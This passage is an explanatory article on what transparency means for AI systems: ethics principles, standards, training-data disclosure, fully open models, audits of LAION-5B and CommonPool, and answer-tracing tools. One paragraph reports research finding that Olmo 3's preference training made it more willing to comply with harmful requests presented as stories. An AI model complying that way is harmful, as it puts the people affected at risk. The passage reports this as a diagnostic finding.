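# What transparency means in practice for AI systems: open data, open code and explained predictions

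## What do AI ethics principles ask for when they ask for transparency?

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means giving people information about an AI system that they could not get just by using it. The information may be about how a company built the system, what the system computes, or why it gave one person a particular answer. Most published statements of AI ethics call for transparency, usually along with fairness, safety and privacy.

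In practice, transparency covers three different acts. A developer can disclose the training data, which is the set of examples the system learned from. A developer can publish the source code, which is the program engineers wrote, or the finished model. Whoever runs the system can explain a single prediction, such as the score that led to a refused loan. An organisation can do any of these without the others, so a statement that simply calls for transparency doesn't specify which one is required.

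### Wide agreement on a word

The best-known survey of AI ethics guidelines, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), collected 84 documents from around the world, 88 percent of them published after 2016. Private companies (19 documents) and government agencies (18) wrote the most. No principle appeared in all 84, but transparency appeared in 73, more than justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

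Some of the agreement behind the figure of 73 comes from how the survey grouped terms. Its transparency category combined eight labels, including explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure. A guideline asking hospitals to explain a diagnosis and one asking ministries to announce their spending on AI would both count as asking for transparency.

Jobin and colleagues found mostly disagreement about transparency. Guidelines differed on what developers should disclose: the source code, how they use data, the evidence for using AI, the system's limitations, the laws that apply, who is responsible, how much money has been invested, or the likely impact. Most guidelines presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve the technology, some cited legal benefits or public trust, and a few tied it to democratic participation. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations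 mainly proposed audits, in which someone other than the developer examines the system. Private companies leaned towards technical solutions, perhaps partly because these let them control what outsiders see. One guideline suggested making sure AI meets public expectations instead of requiring that people be able to understand it.

Official wording can be just as open-ended. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* asks organisations to give "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". They should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and help them understand in general terms what such systems can and cannot do. They should also give people harmed by an output the information they need to challenge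 it and, "where feasible and useful", offer plain information on the "sources of data/input, factors, processes and/or logic" behind a result.

The principle does not specify who judges what is feasible or useful, so in the first instance the company decides. Because of the "and/or", a bank could arguably comply by listing the factors it considered without explaining how it combined them. The accompanying rationale acknowledges that transparency "carries multiple meanings", but states that it does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be trade secrets and may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome. Yet several guidelines in the Zurich survey explicitly ask for source code. A developer that publishes everything and one that publishes only a notice to its customers could therefore each cite a respectable principle.

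### Why the principle does not settle the practice

Transparency also competes with other things people want, and this is harder to fix than vague wording. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) takes an example from a UK House of Lords committee, which declared it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. But some algorithms diagnose medical conditions more accurately than doctors and may not be able to give such an explanation. Applied literally, the committee's rule would deny the more accurate diagnosis to patients who might gladly accept it without an explanation.

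Whittlestone and colleagues grant that what the rule requires depends on what counts as "full and satisfactory", which leaves the hard decision to whoever defines the phrase. They also separate strict trade-offs, where more of one value must mean less of another, from conflicts that exist because of present technology. The conflict between accuracy and intelligibility may be of the second kind, and research may shrink it. Until then, somebody has to choose between them, and the principle gives no guidance on how to do so.

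Drafters could write narrower principles, but fewer people would sign them. Whittlestone and colleagues cite the pledge by some companies not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. It is specific enough to hold a company to, but it applies to only one sector, and many people refuse to sign it. Almost everyone can sign a promise to benefit humanity because it rules out so little.

Detailed guidance has the same problem. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) examined how defence organisations in the United States and Australia had turned their AI principles into procedures. One US Department of Defense unit, for instance, gives its programme managers worksheets with questions such as whether they have clearly defined the tasks, but no criteria for a good answer. Blanchard and colleagues argue that choosing a transparency mechanism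 is a value judgement, and so is choosing how to measure compliance, since an organisation that measures it only in numbers will probably get superficial compliance.

Doctors have worked with very general principles for decades, but Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found four things that medicine has and AI development lacks (*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, 2019).

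- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty. A company that builds a scoring system owes its main duty to shareholders, and the person being scored is often not even the customer.
- Medicine has a long professional history in which scandals produced specific rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on human beings.
- Hospitals have tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and institutional policies. AI developers have few such methods with a record of working outside universities.
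- A negligent doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice suit. A programmer expelled from a professional society can go on programming.

The last of these is probably the most important for transparency, because those who must disclose information often don't want to. Mittelstadt proposes questions to ask about any statement of principles. For most of the 84 documents, two of these are hard to answer: how anyone will know whether the principles are being followed, and what happens if they aren't.

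### Does reading a code change what developers do?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional societies in computing, affects ethical decisions in software development. The code covers professional conduct broadly, so the experiment is more relevant to written principles in general than to transparency specifically.

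The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked each to imagine starting as lead developer at an invented company. They randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the ACM code was central to the company's culture and saw a short version of it. The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas on matters such as collecting user data, being honest with a customer, or taking an employer's code home. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

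The two groups did not differ by a statistically significant margin on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. Dropping the few students who seemed not to have looked at the code did not change this result.

This result deserves some weight, but less than it often gets. In the dilemma on user data, 59 percent of the professionals who saw the code chose the second of the two actions, compared with 46 percent of those who did not, and the students leaned the same way (52 percent compared with 35). With 11 dilemmas, a gap like that may well be luck, but it may also be a modest real effect that 168 people were too few to confirm. The participants only reported what they would do, which is easier than doing it. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tests the effect of the code's text separately from that of a general ethical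 tone.

A side result is more useful. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars cut emissions only when it detected an official test. Nineteen students brought up the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were more willing. Nobody assigned the students to follow the news, so the 19 may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the result is consistent with Mittelstadt's account of how medicine learned from particular disasters. He also cites a meta-analysis of professional codes in general, which pooled many earlier studies. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect when organisations enforced them and built them into their culture.

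The people who apply a principle have to interpret much of it themselves. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, between February and April 2021. Each had read a summary of the Australian government's AI ethics principles. Transparency and explainability came up in 18 of the 21 interviews.

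Most of those who discussed transparency meant explaining a system's decisions. Others drew on the scientific norm that results must be reproducible, and so talked about releasing source code and using public datasets. One wanted clients to be open about whether they had followed the system's recommendations, which developers cannot disclose for them. The obstacles they named were that cleaning up code for release takes time and money and usually lowers the code's commercial value, and that clients often own the data.

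One participant in the study by Sanderson and colleagues linked transparency to open science and reproducible results, and also held that nobody needs an explanation once a system has been shown to work most of the time. That position is coherent, but it is hard to state when "transparency" can mean either openness or explanation. The sample is small and comes from a single public research agency, so the proportions mean little for commercial developers, but the study shows how differently colleagues who have read the same principles can understand the word.

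### One loan model and three disclosures

A very small example makes the three meanings easier to keep apart. Suppose a bank uses two facts about each loan applicant. J is 1 if the applicant has a permanent job and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the applicant has savings and 0 otherwise. The model computes

score = 20 + 30J + 10S + 20JS

and the bank approves anyone who scores 50 or more. The last term counts only for people who have both a job and savings. With two yes-or-no facts there are just four kinds of applicant.

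| Applicant | J | S | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 20 | Refused |
| Savings only | 0 | 1 | 20 + 10 = 30 | Refused |
| Job only | 1 | 0 | 20 + 30 = 50 | Approved |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 20 + 30 + 10 + 20 = 80 | Approved |

The *training data* are the bank's records of whether each past borrower had a job, had savings, and repaid. Suppose 20 percent of the borrowers with neither a job nor savings repaid, 30 percent of those with only savings, 50 percent of those with only a job, and 80 percent of those with both.

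The *source code* is the program the bank's engineers wrote. It sets the general form of the score, a + bJ + cS + dJS, gives instructions for calculating a, b, c and d from the records, and applies the cut-off of 50.

The *model weights* are the numbers that training produces, here 20, 30, 10 and 20. This example is small enough that anyone can find them by subtraction. Borrowers with neither a job nor savings repaid 20 percent of the time, so a is 20. A job alone raises the rate from 20 to 50, so b is 30, and savings alone raise it from 20 to 30, so c is 10. These add up to 60 for someone with both, but the actual rate in the records is 80, so d is the remaining 20. A large language model has billions of weights, which can't be found by subtraction, but they also determine how the model turns an input into an output.

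A *prediction* is the model's output for one case, for example the score of 30 for an applicant with savings and no job.

Suppose the bank tries to be transparent by opening its training data. Outsiders can then check whether the records are accurate and whom they leave out. They may notice that the bank knows nothing about people it never lent to. They would learn much less if the bank published only a description of the records. Even with the full records, they cannot tell where the bank set the cut-off or whether its model uses savings at all.

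Publishing the source code alone shows readers the cut-off and that the model looks only at jobs and savings, which might settle a suspicion that it uses postcodes. But without the weights, nobody can score an applicant. Weller, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, warns in the 2017 workshop paper *Challenges for Transparency* that because a learning system consists of algorithms and data, access to just one of them may tell people little.

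With both the code and the weights, the reader can fill in the whole table. Savings raise every applicant's score but never change the outcome. A rise from 20 to 30 still means refusal, and 50 was already enough for approval, so the outcome depends only on the job. The reader still can't tell from the code and weights whether the numbers can be trusted, because that depends on the records behind them. The same gap exists for an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer has released its data and training code.

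The bank's last option is to explain the prediction. It might write to the applicant with savings and no job: "We refused you because you have no permanent job. With one, you would have scored 80." This is probably more useful to her than all the other disclosures combined. But she can't tell from it whether the bank applies the same rule to other applicants, whether the rule is sensible, or whether the explanation is true, since she has only the bank's word for it.

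The letter could also be much worse without containing a false statement. "We considered your employment and your savings" is accurate and names the factors, as the OECD principle calls for, but it may lead her to save money when savings could never have changed the answer. The OECD's rationale does suggest naming the "determinant factors" or explaining why similar-looking cases came out differently, but only as options that an organisation "may consider". Either would have shown that more savings would not have helped her.

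### Who is asking, and who benefits

No single disclosure is best, because people want different things from it. Weller lists eight purposes that an explanation can serve. A developer wants to find faults. A user wants a sense of what the system will do next, or the reason for a decision so they can contest it. Society needs some understanding of the technology's strengths and weaknesses. An expert, perhaps from a regulator, wants to trace a decision step by step after something has gone wrong. Explanations can also help with safety testing. In the loan example, the applicant needs her letter, but a regulator who suspects discrimination would learn very little from a thousand such letters and much more from the model's weights and the records.

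The remaining two purposes on the list serve the deployer, the company that provides the system to users. It may offer an explanation so that customers feel comfortable and keep using the product, or so that they click and buy. Weller distinguishes the *audience* of such an explanation, the customer, from its *beneficiary*, the company. Even a true explanation can serve the company this way if the company chose it from many true ones to suit its own goals.

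Weller supports the worry with an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978. Researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. When they gave no reason, 60 percent of people let them in. That rose to 94 percent when they said they were in a rush, and to 93 percent when they gave the empty reason that they had to make copies. People refused a loan have more cause to read an explanation closely, but the experiment does suggest that a reason can satisfy people regardless of its content. An empty explanation would also meet a transparency principle that requires only "an explanation".

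### From a principle to something an inspector can check

A good reply to this scepticism is that principles were never meant to be enough on their own, and that they can shape what later rules cover. Whittlestone and colleagues, though critical of principles, say they can form a basis for professional commitments, standards and regulation. Mittelstadt allows that if AI ethics led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards the people affected, the approach could count as a success. But he worries that a company's public commitment to ethics can also give lawmakers a reason to hold off on regulating.

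The IEEE, a professional body of engineers that also writes standards, began an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. Its reports, *Ethically Aligned Design*, are among the 84 documents in the Zurich survey. The initiative also led to a technical standard, IEEE 7001, published in 2021, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. Lawmakers have also required disclosure in laws such as the EU's AI Act.

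A standard can divide transparency into parts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does a little of this in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023) lists "accountable and transparent" separately from "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. Roughly, transparency covers what happened in the system, explainability covers how it reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it did so and what the output means to the person reading it. For the applicant with savings only, transparency means telling her that the model scored her at 30 and the bank refused her. Explainability means showing her that the score was 20 plus 10, against a cut-off of 50. Interpretability means telling her that the bank expects about three in ten borrowers like her to repay. The split is useful because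 a bank can fail on any one of these and pass on the others. NIST (2026) has since released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for super intelligence), for public comment.

IEEE 7001 turns transparency into a scale. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which applies to robots and to software such as loan recommendation systems. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information, relevant to the causes of a decision, to a particular stakeholder in a form meaningful to them. The five stakeholder groups are users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system gets a separate level for each group, from 0 (no transparency) to at most 5, and each level is defined by a feature that an assessor can judge present or absent.

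For users of a robot, level 1 of the standard is a manual, level 2 is an interactive simulation, level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is a function that answers "what would you do if...?". The levels for accident investigators start with a recording device and go up to a log of the reasons for each major decision, with tools for reading it. Certifiers start with technical documents, and at higher levels may need the source code and details of where the training data came from. The standard thus provides for open data and open code to be disclosed to examiners and for predictions to be explained mainly to users, a distinction most ethics principles do not make.

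Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the scale has limits. A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a buyer learns almost nothing from a claim of compliance without the level for each of the five groups. Under the standard, an assessment of a system's risks determines how much transparency it needs. Some of the higher levels called for techniques that did not yet exist in usable form when the drafters wrote them. The drafters also disagreed about whether a plain log is enough or whether people need an explanation in context, since an explanation generated by the system is an interpretation and can introduce errors.

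## What can outsiders learn when training data is disclosed?

What outsiders can learn depends mostly on how much the developer discloses, which can range from a paragraph about the training data to every document, published online. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides disclosure into five levels. The table applies them to the bank from the loan example, assuming it trained its model on 10,000 past loans.

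| Level | What outsiders get | What the bank would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the data | Size, sources, cleaning steps, whether it includes personal or copyrighted material | A note that the data cover 10,000 loans from 2015 to 2020, without duplicates |
| Description of the supply chain | Who collected and labelled the data, with what consent or licence, and for what pay | The name of the credit bureau that sold it some of the records |
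| Membership queries | A yes or no on whether a given item is in the data | An answer to a borrower who asks whether her loan is among the records |
| Access to a part | Some of the data | 500 of the records |
| Access to the whole | All of the data | All 10,000 records |

The levels mostly build on one another. Anyone who holds all 10,000 records can describe them, look up one borrower or draw a sample. The supply chain is the exception, because the records don't show whether the borrowers agreed to this use or what the bank paid the people who typed in the data. A developer that publishes every record still has to explain where the records came from.

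### The least disclosure that serves each purpose

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. A statement that the data include copyrighted works won't help her, because that is true of almost any large collection of web text. She needs at least a membership query, which checks whether a specific item is in the data. A man who wants to know whether his name and photograph are in the data needs one too, although a general description might be enough if he only wants to avoid products that use any personal data. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to answer membership queries.

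Answering one is also hard because someone has to define a match. Suppose the novel contains the sentence "The lighthouse keeper counted the ships twice before supper", and the training data contain "Before supper, the keeper of the lighthouse counted the ships twice". The longest run of words they share is "counted the ships twice", which is four words. If the developer searches for runs of five words or more, it can truthfully answer no. If it searches for runs of four, it will find this sentence, but it will also find "at the end of" in nearly every book. A French translation of the novel would share no runs at all. Many of the answers therefore depend on the definition, and Shen and colleagues warn that developers could take advantage of this.

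Researchers have another reason to look inside the data, which is to check whether a model was trained on the questions in a benchmark, a fixed test used to compare models. If it was, its score will be too high. For example, if 20 of 100 questions were in the training data and the model can really solve half of the rest, it may score 20 + 40 = 60 instead of 50. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) mention experiments in which models improved on a test as much from meaningless rewards as from rewards for correct answers, apparently because they had already seen the test. A developer's description of how it removed test questions gives some assurance, but a researcher needs a membership query to check for a particular question.

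To check whether the data represent the people a system will serve, an auditor needs to see all of the data or a large random sample. A sample works well for measuring common content. If 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen documents are in Arabic, the share in the whole collection is very probably between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. Rare content is hard to measure this way, as the cases below show. The sample has to be random because a developer that chooses which documents to show can make almost any dataset look balanced.

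### Datasheets, and the trouble with checking them

Most disclosures so far describe the data, and the usual model comes from electronics. Manufacturers supply a component with a datasheet that lists its characteristics and recommended uses. In 2018, *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed the same for data. In their datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should and shouldn't use it for, and who will maintain it. Another group proposed a "nutrition label" for datasets the same year. According to Shen and colleagues, academic advocacy of this kind helped bring about the data summaries that California and the EU now require.

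A datasheet is most useful to someone deciding whether to use a dataset, and writing one makes the creators answer questions they might not otherwise have asked themselves. But readers have to trust the answers. A laboratory can check a food label by testing the food. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48 percent of the products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Nobody can check a description of training data in the same way by testing the finished AI model.

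Shen and colleagues give several reasons why outsiders cannot fully check a developer's account of its training data by testing the model. A model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract the text does not show that it was absent from the data. Sources also overlap, so a sentence from a newspaper may have reached the model through the newspaper's site or a blog that quoted it. And testers cannot learn from a model's answers whether people gave consent or whether workers received the pay the developer reports.

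Omissions from a developer's list of training sources are especially hard to catch. A tester who suspects that the developer used a particular dataset can check with statistical methods, such as comparing the probability the model assigns to the suspect text with the probability it assigns to similar text it has not seen. But the tester has to have a dataset in mind, so checking that the list is complete would mean testing everything that isn't on it.

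### Models released with all their data

A few developers avoid this problem by publishing the training data themselves. People in the field call their models fully open, to distinguish them from open-weight models, whose training data may not be published. The best-documented fully open family is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle.

The Olmo 3 release of late 2025 includes models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights and the data for every stage of their training. It also includes the code for preparing the data and training the models, the training logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. For each stage, Ai2 published the pool of text it had available and the mix it trained on. The first stage's pool held 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and its mix held about 6 trillion. The second stage concentrated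 on mathematics, code and general knowledge, with a pool of 2 trillion tokens and a mix of only 100 billion. By comparing the pool with the mix, outsiders can examine what Ai2 collected but left out.

Apertus, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, is the other well-known example. *Apertus* (2025) describes the first version, which had up to 70 billion weights and came with scripts for rebuilding its 15 trillion tokens of training data. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the successor, which also takes images and sound. They list every dataset with its version and licence, and all the datasets can be downloaded. They also say they honour website owners' requests not to have their pages used, even for copies that crawlers made before the request. Because the data are public, an owner can check that claim for her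 own site.

Several more fully open models appeared in the second half of 2026. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a 16-billion-weight model and publishes its data mixtures. *SwaFlow* (2026) reuses Olmo 3's text and adds the order in which the models were trained on it, so a researcher who sees an ability appear during training can reconstruct which text came just before. On November 30 Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small models with 1,707 checkpoints.

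The surest way to check that the published data produced the published model is to train it again. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing for the larger Olmo 3 model at about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. A university could repeat the main training run for the smallest Olmicro model, which takes about a day on one machine with eight chips, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*.

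Fully open models are unusual. Xu and colleagues say that they are becoming rarer as development gets more expensive, and that they are still less capable than open-weight models.

### What the Stanford Internet Observatory found in LAION-5B

The best-known discovery in open training data was made in LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion image links with captions that the non-profit LAION released in 2022. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image generators, on parts of it.

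In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for child sexual abuse material in the LAION-5B dataset. Possessing such images is a crime, so he could not browse the collection. He instead combined four automatic methods, described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). The first two compare fingerprints, short codes that software computes from an image, with those of images already known to child-protection organisations. One matches only exact copies of a file, while the other, PhotoDNA, also matches resized or slightly altered copies. The third method searches for images that closely resemble those already found. The fourth uses classifiers, programs that estimate whether a new image belongs to the same category. Outside organisations checked the new candidates.

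He found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to a 404 Media article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. That is roughly one suspected image in every 1.8 million. A random sample of 100,000 images would very probably have contained none, so finding them required access to all of the data or a very large part of it. The true number may well be higher, since fingerprint matching detects only images that someone has already reported.

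LAION immediately took its datasets offline "in an abundance of caution" (Fortune, 2023). In August 2024, after working with Stanford and with child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) described it as the first dataset of its kind to be cleaned this way. It had removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*.

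Cleaning the list did not change the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had trained. Thiel's report recommended that developers stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) noted that the company Runway had recently removed one version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets.

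Supporters of open data can fairly cite this case, because no outsider could have run these checks on a secret dataset. It is weaker evidence that problems are found quickly when many people can inspect the data. A user flagged a suspicious example to Hugging Face in August 2022, and seven months later one of LAION's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Thiel, who had the tools and contacts for a systematic search, ran one only after another researcher tipped him off. He said that nobody should have released a scrape of the entire internet without "a lot more rigorous attention", and did not conclude that such datasets should be open.

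### Counting personal documents in CommonPool

In April 2023, researchers released DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions, as a successor to LAION-5B. They took the links from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, filtered out images that software flagged as explicit, and added a tool that blurs faces by default. They wrote in the datasheet that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". People have since downloaded the DataComp datasets more than 2 million times.

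Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined what that sentence in the datasheet meant in practice. In April 2025 they downloaded the official small version, a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or one in every thousand. One program read the text inside the images, and another flagged names, card numbers and other personal details. The second program made many mistakes, such as taking random digits for account numbers, so the researchers checked the flagged images by hand and counted only those they could confirm.

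Hong and colleagues counted résumés cautiously. They found 3,770 possible résumés and cover letters by searching for keywords, and could still download 3,634 of them. Discarding illegible and invented ones left 805. They then kept only the 168 that they could match to a real person online, usually on LinkedIn, by at least three details such as job title, city and year of graduation. The sample was a thousandth of CommonPool, so the best estimate for the whole dataset is about 168,000, with a margin of error from 136,000 to 200,000. They emphasise the bottom of that range, "at least 136,000".

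Some of the résumés gave home addresses, disabilities or dates of birth, in some cases those of the applicant's children. The researchers found passports, driving licences, birth certificates and credit cards with their security codes elsewhere in the sample. They estimated that the face-blurring tool had missed the faces in at least 100 million images. In a group of 139 images that they examined by hand, it had marked only 119.

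These figures are probably too low, because the searches covered only English text and left out people with no public profile. CommonPool also consists of links, which gradually stop working. In the sample, 21.4 percent no longer worked, some because the website had blocked the download, so anyone who audits the dataset now sees less than the people who trained models on it in 2023. A model also may not be able to reproduce a document it was trained on. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether any popular commercial model had used CommonPool, since companies seldom disclose their training data.

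The audit is still a good illustration of what access adds to description. The datasheet was honest, and a reader could have guessed from it that there were personal documents in the collection. But it gave no numbers, and it could not have revealed that the blurring tool was failing on so many faces. The audit needed only a sample, because résumés are fairly common at about one in 76,000 images, but it had to be a very large one. (The harm that publishing such data can itself do is a cost of openness, and belongs with the other costs.)

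### Tracing an answer back to training text

Outsiders who have the full training data can also search it for text that matches a particular answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for Ai2's models. For one of them, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. The tool works in five steps.

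1. It finds every run of words in the answer that also appears word for word in the training data, and extends each run as far as the match holds. Runs may not continue past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs. To score a run, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, and low scores win. If "of" is one token in 40 and "the" is one in 20, then "of the" scores 1 in 800. Two words that each occur once in 100,000 tokens score 1 in 10 billion. For an answer of 450 tokens it keeps 23 runs, or 5 percent of the length.
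3. It fetches up to ten documents for each run.
4. It merges runs that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with a standard search-engine formula, which favours those that share unusual words with the question and the answer.

The first step is fast because the tool searches an index instead of reading through the training data each time. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically, like a dictionary, by the words that follow it. To find the longest match for "Space Needle was built for", the tool finds where that phrase would belong in the list, and the longest match has to be one of the two neighbouring entries. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so even with 4.6 trillion entries a lookup takes only about 42 comparisons.

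In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool showed documents containing the same words, with links to the original web pages, so a user could judge whether those pages were reliable. In another example, the model solved a mathematics competition problem, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the data from the last stage of training.

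Liu and colleagues say that users should not conclude from a match that the model gave the answer because of the document, or treat the document as a citation. Thousands of pages mention the Space Needle, and the tool displays at most ten for each run. The model would almost certainly have written the same sentence if any one of those pages had been missing from its training data. A match can even be a coincidence of sorts. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models completed passages word for word by piecing together fragments of other texts, even though the passages themselves were not in the training data.

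The tool can also miss real influence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables, which changes the wording but not what the program does. It did well on fragments of seven tokens, which often contained nothing to rename. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a method designed for the purpose, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share. Changing every tenth word of a copied essay would defeat it in the same way.

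To show that some data caused a behaviour, researchers have to change the data and see whether the behaviour changes too. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes an attempt by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty to find out where Olmo 3 gets its social reasoning, the ability to interpret people's feelings and intentions. They sampled 5.68 million of its 1.26 billion training documents and used a mathematical technique called influence functions to estimate how much each had shaped the model's answers on four benchmarks. Literature and other writing rich in dialogue had an unusually large estimated influence on social reasoning. They then made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, and its score on the social benchmark fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. Unlearning only approximates training the model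 without those documents, but it is much better evidence than a matching phrase in the training data.

### What the data leave undecided

Even complete data do not determine how a model behaves. Suppose the bank has records of 900 borrowers in cities and 100 in the countryside. Its engineers can count each rural record nine times, so that both groups carry equal weight in training, or they can leave the records as they are. The two models may treat rural applicants quite differently even though the data are the same. For this reason, Shen and colleagues conclude that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

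Later training can also change a model in ways that nobody could predict from the web text alone. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examined this stage in Olmo 3. In September 2026 Ai2 reported that the training had made the model more capable overall but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as part of a story.

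Goodfire's results also show how much outsiders can learn when open data cover every stage of training. The researchers traced part of the problem to pairs of answers in which the one marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other discouraged it. They could then change those examples and test whether the model improved. They also found a change that people would be unlikely to test for, a greater willingness to write stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. The account comes from Ai2, which has an interest in showing that its openness is useful, but the data are public and others can repeat the work.

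Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what is in a dataset tells people little about why it is there, and that they need the reasons to contest the choice. For example, large AI companies run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know what rules determine which pages the crawlers visit first. Research on web crawlers suggests that such rules can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites. Orr adds that developers write their documentation afterwards and present improvised decisions as an orderly plan, which hides where they could have chosen differently. Requiring more detail in data summaries would not fix that, and the summaries companies have published under the new laws are vague anyway.

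Ettinger and colleagues argue that a release should open up the whole process of building a model. Ai2, which develops fully open models, has published the code it used to filter and mix its training text. Someone who disagrees with one of those choices can change it and train a small model to see what difference it makes. But the code doesn't record why Ai2 made the choice, so outsiders still depend on the developer to explain its reasons.

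## What can outsiders learn when code and model weights are published?

Published code can reveal a whole decision rule or very little of it, depending on whether people wrote the rule or a program learned it from examples. Suppose that, instead of using a model, a programmer at the bank in the loan example had typed in "approve anyone with a permanent job". Anyone who read that line would know how the bank treats every applicant. The bank's real program contains only the formula a + bJ + cS + dJS and instructions for calculating a, b, c and d from past loans.

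Now suppose a second bank runs the same program on its own past loans, and its borrowers with only savings repaid more often than those with only a job.

| Past borrowers | Repaid, first bank | Repaid, second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| Savings only | 30% | 50% |
| Job only | 50% | 30% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |

For the second bank, the program calculates that a is 20, b is 30 − 20 = 10 and c is 50 − 20 = 30. These add up to 60, so d is again 20, and the score is 20 + 10J + 30S + 20JS. The first bank gives an applicant with a job but no savings a score of 50 and approves her, while the second gives her 30 and refuses her. Both banks use the same code, so nobody can tell from the code alone which one will lend to her.

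In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

The code used to train a model shows some of the engineers' choices, such as which facts the model takes in and what measure the program optimises when it sets the weights. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an example with invented data. A program that minimised the average error produced a model that was right for 97 percent of the majority group and 58 percent of the minority. When it minimised the error of whichever group fared worst, the figures were 83 and 82 percent. An outsider could see from the code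 which error the engineers had chosen to minimise, but would need the data or the model to find out how much that choice affected each group's results.

### A DNA program that discarded data

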